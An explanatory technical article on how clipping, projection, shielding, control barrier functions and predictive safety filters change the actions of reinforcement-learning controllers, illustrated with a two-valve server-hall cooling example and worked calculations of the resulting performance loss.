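# Effects of action clipping and safety-layer projection on reinforcement-learning controllers

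## Learned controllers and the bounds placed on their actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise its later scores. Engineers have used it to run chillers, data-centre cooling and robots. The controller's commands, such as a valve opening or a temperature setpoint, often pass through a limit before they reach the equipment. This limit may be a mechanical stop, a software check or a value entered by an operator. If the limit changes a command, it immediately changes what the equipment does, and it also affects the learning if the controller is still learning.

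### States, actions, rewards and returns

Control engineers call the equipment under control the *plant*. A small example is a server hall with two air-handling units, each of which blows air across a chilled-water coil. Each coil has a valve that regulates its water flow. The valve openings, u1 and u2, range from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), and a learned controller sets both every five minutes.

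The *state* is the description of the plant that the controller uses to make its decision, here the hall temperature, the temperature of the incoming water and the electrical load of the servers. The *action* is the pair (u1, u2). The *reward* is a single number returned after each action, for example the negative of the energy the cooling used in those five minutes, with a further deduction if the hall grew too warm. Real systems have the same elements but more variables. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the chiller plants of a university and a commercial building using a state of 50 sensor readings. Their actions had 12 components, including setpoints and on/off switches, and the reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over a five-minute step. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center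 cooling using model-predictive control*, worked on a Google data centre that is closer to the two-valve hall, setting the fan speed and valve opening of many dozens of air-handling units.

Cooling the hall hard before the afternoon peak costs energy now and may save more later, so a controller that chased only the next reward would do badly. The learner aims instead at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with the later ones shrunk:

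G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The designer chooses the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a kilowatt-hour used an hour from now counts about 0.89 times as much as one used now. A plant that uses 10 kWh at every step forever has a return of −10/(1 − 0.99) = −1,000. Some designers drop the discount and look ahead over a fixed period. Luo and colleagues did so because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

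A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters for the future. Plants meet this condition approximately at best, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge this about their own sensor readings. A cap on a valve affects what comes next, so if the readings don't include the cap, the state is incomplete.

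The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps the controller's observations to an action. For a warm hall under heavy load, it might output (0.8, 0.5). Training adjusts the network's parameters. A policy is *frozen* if its parameters no longer change while it runs.

Many methods also train a *critic*, which estimates the expected return from a state, V(s), or from a state and an action, Q(s, a). For the hall at 27 °C, V is the expected return from following the policy. Q for (0.8, 0.5) is the expected return from using those two openings now and following the policy afterwards. One common way to correct the critic is to move Q(s, a), after each step, towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and π(s′) is the policy's action in s′.

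In *actor-critic* learning, the policy is the actor. It outputs actions, the critic scores them, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher scores. If the critic scores (0.7, 0.6) above (0.8, 0.5) for the warm hall, the next update moves the policy's output towards (0.7, 0.6). This works as intended only if the scores are for the actions that the plant actually received.

### Proposed and executed actions

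Suppose an operator suspects a leak in the first unit and caps u1 at 0.4. The policy still outputs (0.8, 0.5), its *proposed action*, but the valves move to (0.4, 0.5), the *executed action*. The second valve is at the position the policy output, but that position may now be wrong, because the policy chose 0.5 to go with 0.8.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) formalized this gap in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action MDP adds one function to an ordinary MDP, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that the plant receives action a in state s when the policy is π. If nothing intervenes, P_A equals the policy's probability of choosing a, and the model reduces to an ordinary MDP. Because P_A takes the whole policy as input rather than a single proposed action, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the network's internals before letting it act.

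The override can also be treated as part of the plant. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a *safety filter*, meaning any mechanism that checks proposed actions and changes those it does not allow. The learner chooses action a in state s, but the next state and reward depend on φ(s, a), the action that the filter lets through. They call the result the *filtered MDP*. In the two-valve hall under the operator's cap, a command of 0.8 is then another way to open the first valve to 0.4. Luo and colleagues took the same approach with their building management system, the software that runs a building's equipment. They counted its safety checks, which could modify an action before passing it on, as part of the transition rule.

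Both descriptions are true of the same plant, but they differ in whether the learner records 0.8 or 0.4 as the action that goes with the reward. Several problems with action bounds arise from which value is recorded.

A bound can also be applied before the controller chooses an action. The controller of Luo and colleagues had no actor network, partly because it is difficult to build one whose outputs satisfy many constraints. At each step it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that already met the known limits on actions, dropped those likely to push a sensor reading out of range, and used its critic's predictions to choose among the rest. If those limits include the cap on u1, such a controller looks for the best u2 to go with a u1 of at most 0.4. When a correction is applied after an actor has chosen, the actor can't choose u2 again to suit the corrected u1. Luo and colleagues' plants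 had both kinds of bound, since the building management system could still alter the chosen action.

### Hardware, safety layers and operators

The simplest bounds are physical. A valve cannot open past fully open, and some equipment tolerates only gradual movement. Lazic and colleagues limited how far each fan and valve could move between consecutive 30-second steps, because large changes may wear out the hardware over time. Physical limits can also change unintentionally. Langlois and Everitt include damaged actuators among the causes of modified actions. If a valve jams at 0.4 while opening, a command of 0.8 has the same effect as it would under a cap of 0.4.

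Designers also add their own bounds. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attached a *safety layer* to the policy network, citing data-centre cooling as one motivating case. A model trained beforehand on logged data predicts how each safety-related reading, such as a temperature, will respond to the proposed action. The layer then makes the smallest change to the action that keeps every predicted reading below its limit. They also describe a cruder method used in production systems, where an alarm triggers a switch to an inefficient but conservative backup policy. Lazic and colleagues used a simpler bound than either, confining each control to a safe range taken from historical data. They suggested that a site without such data could start with a narrow range and widen it gradually.

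Site operators also set limits. An operator may cap a valve during maintenance, or because a unit rattles, and lift the cap a few days later. Luo and colleagues' controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, some of which depended on values that the facility manager had picked. At times no action satisfied all the constraints, so the controller produced none. The engineers then had to work out which constraints to relax with Trane, the company that supplied the building management system. Facility managers had never before needed to write down their limits so rigorously.

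### Bounds in training and bounds in operation

The effect of a bound on a learned controller depends heavily on whether the bound was present during training, and also on whether the policy is frozen or still learning.

Some designers apply the same bound in training and in operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots in competitive games, does this with each policy's safety filter and describes the consistency as critical. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out the risk that a policy frozen after such training may rely on the filter to correct it. A policy that keeps learning behind the filter faces *action aliasing*, in which several proposed actions become the same executed action and the learner cannot tell them apart by their outcomes.

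A bound may exist only during training. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who overrides an autonomous car to keep it from driving off the road, but who is absent once the car is in service. If the policy is frozen, it may depend on interventions that no longer happen. If learning continues, the controller has to learn what the previously blocked actions do while operating the real system.

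The operator's cap on u1 is an example of the remaining case, in which a bound appears only in operation. Designers create the same situation on purpose when they train a policy normally and add a filter at the end. Bista calls this approach simple but notes that the policy may never learn to act safely by itself. A frozen policy may end up in states it never learned to handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots whose policies learn from recorded demonstrations. A policy that is still learning may attribute the results of the executed action to the one it proposed, which makes its value estimates inaccurate.

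Whether a controller is frozen or learning can depend on the timescale. Luo and colleagues retrained their model once a day on the data collected up to then, so it behaved like a frozen controller within a day but like a learning one over a month. The model would therefore stay fixed during a cap that lasted an afternoon, but would be retrained many times during one that lasted all summer.

### Why an operator's cap is a harder case

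Most published experiments use a fixed bound. Dalal and colleagues use constant limits in their safety layer. Oh and colleagues prove their results for a filter, plant dynamics and rewards that do not change over time. The bound can also change by design, as in *FAITH* (2026), which learns its filter alongside the policy. The policy trains through the changing filter and can adapt to its interventions.

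The controller may not know about an operator's cap. If the state doesn't include the cap, the same readings and proposed action can produce different results on different days. To the learner, this looks like a change in the plant, and plants do change. Luo and colleagues saw chillers lose performance as dirt and mineral scale built up, and temperature sensors drift until they were recalibrated. The software that turned their controller's actions into raw equipment commands also changed several times during the live experiment. If the hall responds weakly to the first valve, the cause could as easily be a fouled coil as a cap.

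The cap can also change from 0.4 one day to 0.7 the next, or be removed entirely. Training under a fixed cap of 0.4 would prepare the policy only for that cap. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with a limit on a temperature reading. The formula for the limit combined live measurements with values chosen by the facility manager, which could change over time.

A bound often applies to only one of several variables, so its effects are easy to underestimate. In Lazic and colleagues' model of their server floor, a unit's valve position helps to predict the temperature of the air leaving that unit. That air temperature helps to predict temperatures in the cold aisles, the corridors that supply the servers with cool air, and each aisle prediction draws on as many as six nearby units. A cap on one valve can therefore affect readings some distance away, and the controller can still adjust every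 other control in response, well or badly.

There may be very little data to learn any of this from. With one record every five minutes, a cap of four hours in a month leaves 48 records, whereas Luo and colleagues had about 10,000 from a month.

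## How clipping, projection and shielding change an action

An operator's cap on a valve usually works by *clipping*, which moves each component of the proposed action separately to the nearest value in its own range. The software takes the proposed value u, a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and outputs

clip(u, a, b) = max(min(u, b), a)

If u1 is capped at 0.4, a proposed 0.8 becomes 0.4 and a proposed 0.3 stays at 0.3. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* allows both the lower and upper limits to depend on the state, so applying a cap that tightens when the incoming water gets colder still counts as clipping.

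Clipping needs no model of the plant and takes almost no computing time. It keeps every command within its own range, but guarantees nothing about the hall temperature or any limit that involves both valves at once.

### Projection and the meaning of "closest"

Suppose the two coils share a pump that can supply them only while their valve openings satisfy u1 + u2 ≤ 1, and the policy proposes (0.9, 0.7). Each value is between 0 and 1, so clipping to that range leaves the action unchanged, and the pump can't supply both coils. Capping each valve at 0.5 would enforce the limit, but it would also change (0.9, 0.1), which the pump can supply, to (0.5, 0.1).

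*Projection* treats the two valves together. Its inputs are the proposed action and the *safe action set*, meaning all the actions allowed in the present state. Its output is the member of that set closest to the proposal, which is the solution of a least-squares problem:

executed action = the a in the safe set that minimizes ‖a − proposed action‖²

For the pump limit, projection lowers both valves equally because that is the smallest change that meets the limit. The proposal (0.9, 0.7) exceeds the limit by 0.6, so projection lowers each valve by 0.3, giving (0.6, 0.4). The proposal (0.7, 0.5) exceeds it by 0.2 and also becomes (0.6, 0.4), as does (1.1, 0.9), which a network with unbounded outputs could produce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) analyses this action aliasing, where different proposals become the same action. If the software clips 1.1 to 1.0 before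 projecting, the last proposal becomes (0.55, 0.45) instead.

The split is equal because the projection weights changes in u1 and u2 equally. If the first unit cools the hottest racks, the designer may prefer to disturb it less, and could weight the squared change in u1 four times as heavily by minimizing 4(u1 − 0.9)² + (u2 − 0.7)². The second valve then moves four times as far as the first, the excess of 0.6 splits into 0.12 and 0.48, and the executed action is (0.78, 0.22). The filter in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) includes a matrix of such weights.

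The choice of units can unintentionally act as a weight. Doubling the numbers used to express u1 quadruples its squared changes, and expressing a temperature setpoint in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies its weight by 1.8² = 3.24. Which allowed action is "closest" therefore depends on scaling. The least-squares problem minimizes the size of the change and doesn't include the reward, so another allowed action may well cool the hall more cheaply.

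If the operator instead caps u1 alone at 0.3, clipping turns (0.9, 0.7) into (0.3, 0.7). This result happens to respect the pump limit, but (0.9, 0.9) would become (0.3, 0.9) and break it, because clipping ignores any limit that links the valves. If the safe set only gives each valve its own range, clipping is the same as projection. The squared distance is a sum with one term per valve, so the software can minimize each term separately.

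### Several limits at once

Suppose the second valve must also stay at least 0.3 open, to keep water moving through its coil, and the policy proposes (0.9, 0.4). This action breaks only the pump limit. Correcting for that limit alone gives (0.75, 0.25), which breaks the second valve's minimum. Raising that valve back to 0.3 brings the total to 1.05, over the pump limit again. The true projection is (0.7, 0.3), where both limits bind.

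Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, works out when correcting only the broken limits gives the true projection. It always does when the limits are at right angles to one another, like separate caps on the two valves, because correcting one then has no effect on the others. In general, the software has to check that the corrected action satisfies every limit and that each broken limit's part of the correction pushes towards the safe set. If either check fails, the software can try the possible combinations of binding limits. With two valves and q limits there are at most 1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 combinations, so five limits need at most 16 trials. A general-purpose solver for quadratic programs (least-squares problems with linear limits) would find the same answer.

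If the hall needs u1 + u2 ≥ 0.8 to stay cool, but the operator has capped u1 at 0.3 and the second valve jams whenever it reaches 0.4, no pair of openings meets all the requirements. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that whether an allowed action exists depends only on the safety requirements and the equipment's limits, not on the policy's proposal or the weights in the projection. Retraining the policy or retuning the filter therefore can't resolve such a conflict. Someone has to relax a limit, as Luo and colleagues' engineers had to.

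### A safety layer with learned limits

The pump limit is a formula that an engineer can write down. The effect of a valve on a temperature several metres away usually isn't, and Dalal and colleagues designed their safety layer for this situation. Their model of each safety reading c is linear in the action:

c(next state) ≈ c(present state) + g(present state) · a

Here g is a small neural network that takes the state and outputs, for each action component, how much one unit of that component changes the reading. Training fits g to recorded transitions by least squares. In the paper's experiments, these transitions came from 1,000 episodes of random actions, and one hidden layer of ten neurons was enough.

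If the prediction for a proposed action exceeds the reading's limit C, the layer computes

λ = (c + g · proposed action − C) / (g · g)

and outputs the proposed action minus λg. The numerator is the predicted overshoot. Dividing by g · g converts it into the distance to move along g, the direction in which the reading responds most strongly. If no reading overshoots, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged. The pump limit fits this form with c = 0, g = (1, 1) and C = 1. For the proposal (0.9, 0.7), λ is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the output is (0.6, 0.4), as before.

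With several readings, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This gives the true projection if at most one constraint is active at a time. For the proposal (0.9, 0.4) and a minimum opening of 0.3, the formula outputs (0.75, 0.25), and the 0.25 breaks the minimum. Dalal and colleagues defend the assumption for an object avoiding obstacles, since normally only one obstacle is nearest. The assumption is much less safe for a cooling plant, where a pump limit and a minimum flow can easily be active at the same time. To handle such cases, Dalal and colleagues suggest either learning one model for a group of constraints or trying combinations of active ones. They tested the grouping only briefly, on two constraints in their simplest task.

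The linear model also omits the heat that the servers add to the hall. With both valves shut, a = (0, 0) and the formula predicts no change in temperature, although the hall keeps warming. A designer would have to add a term for this drift.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer in four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay between walls. Over ten training runs of each task, no episode ended in a violation. The usual alternative, penalizing the learner for going near the walls, left many violations. In a box running from 0 to 1, the layer began correcting the ball at 0.1 and 0.9, because an object with inertia needs room to turn. These results therefore support the layer combined with a suitable margin, in simple surroundings. Prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to safety. Holding one random action throughout each recorded episode produced a more accurate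 model than varying the action at every step, but a worse safety layer.

### Why a safe next step is not enough

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a plant can satisfy every constraint now and still be in a state from which no action can prevent a later violation. A filter that looks only one step ahead can let the plant enter such a state, and the safe action set will then be empty. A margin is a rough remedy for this general problem.

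*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and its outflow is between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the policy proposes to open the valve when the level is 97 litres, the level will be at most 99 after one second, so a one-step check allows the action. After two seconds the level may be 101, and the valve isn't yet allowed to shut.

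The remedy is to find a *control invariant* set of states, meaning that from every state in the set, some allowed action keeps the plant in it. If the set lies within the constraints and the filter's model is right, a filter that admits only actions that keep the plant in the set never runs out of safe actions. Most of the more elaborate mechanisms are ways to find such a set or to avoid computing it in full.

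### Shields and fallback actions

A *shield* computes the set in advance from a formal specification. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues write the requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold at all times or after a given event. They combine these requirements with a coarse model of the tank to form a game in which the environment picks any inflow and outflow the model allows and the controller picks an action. An algorithm then finds which of the game's 602 states let the controller avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres.

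A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of actions that are safe in the current state. Luo and colleagues' controller, which generated only candidates that met its known limits, worked in a similar way. A *post-posed* shield checks the chosen action in the current state and replaces it if it is unsafe. This kind can be added to a frozen policy, which needs no information about the shield. A preemptive shield requires a policy that can choose from a changing list, but the policy makes the final choice.

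A post-posed shield's substitute need not be close to the proposed action. Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version uses any fixed safe action. They also propose having the policy rank actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the general method *action replacement* and distinguish it from projection. The replacement can be a random draw from the safe actions or the output of a separate failsafe controller. In the two-valve hall, a filter might fall back to (0.5, 0.5) whenever a proposal exceeds the pump limit. The proposal (0.95, 0.1) exceeds the limit by 0.05. Projection would change it slightly, to (0.925, 0.075), while replacement would nearly halve the first opening and multiply the second by five. Replacement is still useful for commands such as open and shut, where there may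 be no sensible distance to minimize, and when checking many alternatives would take too long.

The shield's guarantee covers every behaviour its model of the plant allows, and no others. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the level to 102.

### Barrier functions

Valve positions and temperatures vary continuously, so a designer can't list their states as in the tank's game. One alternative is a *control barrier function*, a function b of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. In the step-by-step form that Schoellig and colleagues give, the filter takes the state and the proposed action and finds the closest action for which

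b(next state) − b(present state) ≥ −α(b(present state))

The function α sets how fast the plant may approach the edge. If b is 27 °C minus the hall temperature and α is one fifth of b, the hall may warm in the next step by at most 0.2 °C at 26 °C, by at most 0.02 °C at 26.9 °C, and not at all at 27 °C. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) contrast this gradual intervention with filters built directly on an invariant set, which typically act only when the plant reaches the set's edge. Their filter turns such a set into a barrier function and has one parameter that adjusts how early the filter intervenes.

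The filter checks only one step ahead, but the guarantee extends to all later steps if b is valid, meaning that every state in the safe set has an allowed action that meets the condition. At 27 °C, the valves must be able to stop the hall from warming. If this requires opening the first valve to 0.8 and an operator has capped it at 0.3, a barrier function that was valid for the valve's full range is no longer valid. The designer would need a new one, and barrier functions for nonlinear plants are hard to find. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly, but on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with ten points for each of Luo and colleagues' 50 sensor readings would have 10⁵⁰ points.

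### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* plans at every step, which avoids having to compute a large safe set. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) give the filter the current state, the proposed action, a model of the plant and a small *terminal set* of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the hall, the terminal set might be a range of moderate temperatures that an ordinary thermostat can hold. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps every predicted state within the constraints and ends in the terminal set. Among these sequences, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action, so a proposed action that can begin such a sequence goes through unchanged. The filter executes only the first action and searches again at the next step.

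A search can fail even if the previous one succeeded. When this happens, Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter falls back on the route it has already found and plans over the steps that remain until the plant reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prove that in their version the search never fails after its first success, as long as the model's errors stay within a known limit. They construct the next plan from the current one by dropping the action just executed and adding one action from the terminal controller at the end.

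These guarantees depend on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for uncertainty by tightening the constraints along the plan, and their guarantee then holds with a probability the designer chooses. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that minor departures from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimization problem that always has a solution, which steers the plant back to where the filter works. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use a group of neural networks as the model and restrict plans to regions where the networks' predictions are sufficiently certain. On standard simulated tasks, exploration was substantially safer with their filter than with earlier filters based on neural networks.

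A filter's model may need to include an operator's cap. Otherwise, the filter's backup plan may rely on opening the first valve to 0.9 later in the afternoon, which the cap of 0.3 makes impossible.

A safety filter is designed to keep the plant within its constraints, and Wabersich and Zeilinger say that it may not control the plant well by any other measure. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines how a filtered plant can settle at an unwanted equilibrium or cycle endlessly, even when the unfiltered controller would bring it to the right equilibrium. Filters can also cause chattering, a rapid switching between the policy's action and the corrected one.

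### Changes made by the training software

Training software often applies its own bounds. Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments, includes an optional component that clips actions before they reach the simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.transform_action* gives an example in which a proposed (5, −2, 0) executes as (1, −1, 0). Since version 1.0.0, the component presents the learner with an unbounded action space, which is correct for the proposed action but not for the executed one. The clipping component in the foundation's multi-agent library issues a warning, according to *Source code for pettingzoo.utils.wrappers.clip_out_of_bounds*.

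Whether actions are clipped can depend on the learning algorithm. According to a June 2025 answer in the forum thread *How to set boundaries for action in reinforcement leaning?*, MATLAB's toolbox clips actions to the declared limits for DDPG, TD3 and SAC but doesn't enforce those limits for PPO. RLlib, another training library, clipped PPO's actions by default but not those of an algorithm called ARS. A user who switched to ARS reported in *ARS produces actions outside of `action_space` bounds* that 80 to 90 per cent of actions fell outside a range of −3 to 3, with some near 60. Clipping them by hand put the great majority at the two ends of the range.

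Rescaling is easier to overlook. Developers commonly let the policy output values from −1 to 1 and convert them to physical units inside the environment, as Lightning Baselines 3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends. For a valve that runs from 0 to 1, an output of 0.6 then means an opening of 0.8. Suppose a technician enters the operator's cap by changing the top of the valve's range to 0.4. The same output now gives an opening of 0.32, whereas clipping would have given 0.4. The output that used to give 0.3, which the cap allows, now gives 0.12. Rescaling reduces every opening above zero, including those already within the cap.

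Rescaling can also change the result of a projection. If the first valve's normal range is 0.5 to 1 and the second's is 0 to 1, converting both to the range −1 to 1 stretches the first twice as much as the second. Projecting the action (0.9, 0.7) without weights gives (0.6, 0.4) in physical units, but (0.78, 0.22) if the action is rescaled before projection and converted back afterwards.

Such differences can appear between training and operation even if nobody changes a limit. In *Eval agent computes action outside of Environment Bounds*, Langerak's trained policy produced actions outside its declared range. A reply attributed this to a known fault in RLlib, in which the function that returns single actions from a trained policy did not convert them properly to the environment's units. The discrepancy may not appear in the logs. A reply to Claudio in *Callback on_episode_end does not report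 correct actions* explains that the actions RLlib makes available at the end of an episode are the policy's raw, unconverted outputs. An engineer has to repeat the conversion before comparing them with the valve positions.

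## What a frozen policy does under a bound it never trained with

If an operator caps the first valve at 0.4, a frozen policy still outputs the same action as before in any given state. The cap changes which states the plant reaches and can make that action the wrong one.

### From one changed action to an unfamiliar state

Suppose the hall is at 27 °C on a hot afternoon. The policy proposes (0.8, 0.5), but the valves move to (0.4, 0.5). Less chilled water flows, so after five minutes the hall is at 27.3 °C instead of 26.8 °C. That temperature was common in training, so the policy's next proposal is sensible, perhaps (0.9, 0.6), but the cap again holds the first valve at 0.4. After an hour the hall may be at 29 °C. In training, the valves would have opened wide well before then, so the training data contain few or no records of a hall this warm. The network's output at 29 °C is therefore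 extrapolated from cooler states, and training never corrected it. The second valve has no cap, but it follows these poorer proposals too, so the hall may drift further.

When a frozen policy runs under a bound it never trained with, its rule stays the same but its inputs come from a different distribution, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. *Intervention-Robust VLA* measured the effect on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. The two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, take camera images and a written instruction and output hand movements. They had learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. Without a filter, both policies hit the obstacle in every run, though they often finished the task anyway. A barrier-function filter prevented every collision, but π0.5's completion rate fell from 30 to 5 per cent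 on the sponge task and from 45 to 5 per cent on the drawer task. GR00T N1.5's rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent on the drawer task. On the sponge task it rose from 35 to 40 per cent, a difference of one run in 20.

This comparison puts the filter at a slight disadvantage, since pushing through an obstacle is easier than going round it. A second comparison better isolates the cause. The researchers kept the filter and the total of 200 demonstrations, but recorded 150 of them along curved or sideways-shifted paths with no obstacle. Completion rose to between 65 and 75 per cent. The new demonstrations only covered more of the positions into which the filter pushes the arm, and contained nothing about avoiding obstacles or about the filter.

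A policy can also get stuck in an ordinary state. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, combined four policies, each trained to drive a simulated car to a different parking place, and added a predictive safety filter afterwards. In one layout, a wall blocked the route that the combined policy initially favoured. With a filter that followed only that route, the car neither collided nor parked in any of 50 runs. In the run they illustrate, it stopped near the wall. A stationary car observes the same state at every step, so a fixed rule keeps proposing the same blocked route. When the filter instead considered all four candidate routes together and planned two seconds ahead, the car parked in all 50 runs.

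### Lost authority

Some bounds leave the plant unable to recover whatever the policy proposes. Suppose a quantity x should be zero, but any error grows by a fifth at each step unless an action u pushes it back:

x′ = 1.2x + u

The policy is u = −x. Without a bound, each step multiplies x by 0.2, so if a disturbance puts x at 3, x falls to 0.6 and then to 0.12.

A bound that limits u to between −1 and 1 changes the proposed −3 to −1. Recovery takes longer, but x still falls: 3, 2.6, 2.12, 1.54, 0.85, 0.17. If the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, the first step gives 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1, and x keeps growing, to 5.6 after ten steps and 21.7 after twenty.

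The error grows by 0.2|x| per step, and the strongest available push, which control engineers call *control authority*, is the limit U. So x can shrink only if |x| is below 5U, which is 5 when U is 1 and 2.5 when U is 0.5. The system can therefore recover from the starting value of 3 when U is 1, but not when U is 0.5.

Once x is at 3 under the tighter limit, better training can't help, because the plant already receives the strongest push allowed. A policy trained with that limit could only have helped earlier, by keeping x further from 2.5 before the disturbance arrived. The frozen policy wasn't trained to keep this margin. At x = 2.4 it proposes −2.4 under either limit, and its input doesn't indicate whether the state is close to the edge or safely inside it.

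### One capped variable among two

A plant can also have plenty of authority left and still miss its target. Let y be the cooling delivered to the hall, as a fraction of the maximum. Four fifths of it carries over from each step to the next, and the two valves supply the rest:

y′ = 0.8y + 0.1(u1 + u2)

The target is 0.5. The policy holds the first valve steady and uses the second to correct errors:

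u1 = 0.6, u2 = 0.4 + 0.5(0.5 − y)

At the target, the openings are 0.6 and 0.4 and the cooling y stays at 0.5. If an operator caps u1 at 0.3, y falls to 0.47, then to 0.4475, and settles at 0.38. By then the second valve has opened only from 0.4 to 0.46. Opening it to 0.7 would restore y to 0.5, and it can open as far as 1.

The policy responds only to the state it observes, which here is y. When y falls short of the target, the policy opens the second valve slightly, so y settles above the 0.35 it would reach with u2 fixed at 0.4. A policy that reacted ten times as strongly would bring y to 0.457, still short of the target, because it would open the second valve beyond 0.4 only while an error remained.

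Unlike the overheated hall, this plant may never leave the range of states seen in training. During training, a y of 0.38 came from a passing disturbance with both valves working, and a small correction was enough. Under the cap, the same reading requires a much larger correction. The policy can't output both for the same reading, so it needs another input, such as the cap itself or the executed u1. A running total of past errors would also bring y back to 0.5, but it is prone to windup when a valve reaches its bound.

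### What a bound costs in return

The loss has an exact formula, the *performance-difference lemma*, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy that always proposes the same action in the same state,

J(executed) − J(proposed) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( Q(sₜ, executed action) − Q(sₜ, proposed action) ) ]

J(executed) is the expected return under the bound, and J(proposed) is the policy's expected return without it from the same starting state. The sum runs over all time steps t from 0. The states sₜ are those the plant visits under the bound, but Q is the policy's action-value function without the bound. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives the lemma in the same form, with one policy's Q-values and the other's state visits.

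The proof uses a telescoping sum. On average, Q for the executed action equals the reward r plus γV(next state), and Q for the proposed action equals V(current state). Each term in the sum therefore averages γᵗ[r + γV(next state) − V(current state)]. When the terms are added, every V cancels except V(s₀), which equals J(proposed). This leaves the return under the bound minus J(proposed).

We can check the formula on the two-valve loop. Let the reward be −(y − 0.5)², let γ be 0.99, and start at y = 0.38. Under the cap, y stays at 0.38 and the reward is −0.0144 at every step, so the return is −1.44. Without the cap, y would climb back to 0.5 and the return would be −0.03. The difference is −1.41. In the formula, each step contributes −0.0141 before discounting, and the discount weights add up to 100, which also gives −1.41. Each contribution is small because Q is calculated as if the cap disappeared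 after that step, but the total is large because the cap applies at every step.

If Q varies smoothly with the action, the formula gives a limit on the loss. Suppose that changing an action by a distance d never changes Q by more than L·d. If no correction is larger than D, then

loss ≤ L·D / (1 − γ)

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) derives a result of this form for policies that imitate an expert. For the two-valve loop, D is 0.3 and L is about 0.054 over the states and actions that matter, which gives a limit of 1.61, a little above the true loss of 1.41. That value of L depends on knowing exactly where the plant would settle. Allowing for every y between 0 and 1 raises L to 0.22 and the limit to 6.7.

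For a real controller L is unknown, and general formulas for it give very large values. For a smoothed form of Q, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) obtains

L = L_R + γ·L_P·V_max

L_R and L_P are the fastest rates at which the reward and the next-state probabilities can change with the action, and V_max is the largest possible size of the return. If the cooling plant uses at most 10 kWh per step, V_max is 1,000. With L_P = 1 and a constant correction of 0.4, the limit allows a loss of nearly 40,000, although every possible return lies between −1,000 and 0. The limit is this loose partly because the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, enters through both V_max and the sum over time. It also treats every correction as harmful, although some terms in the exact formula can be positive.

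In some cases the limit on the loss doesn't exist. If the plant has no randomness, as in both numerical examples, even a tiny change of action is certain to produce a different next state, so L_P is infinite. Q can also jump, for example when a slightly different command makes a chiller trip. If the drifting plant's reward is −x², the effect of u on Q grows with x, so an L measured for |x| up to 3 is far too small at |x| = 21.7. Under the tighter action limit, x² eventually grows by 44 per cent per step while the discount shrinks it by 1 per cent, so the loss is infinite.

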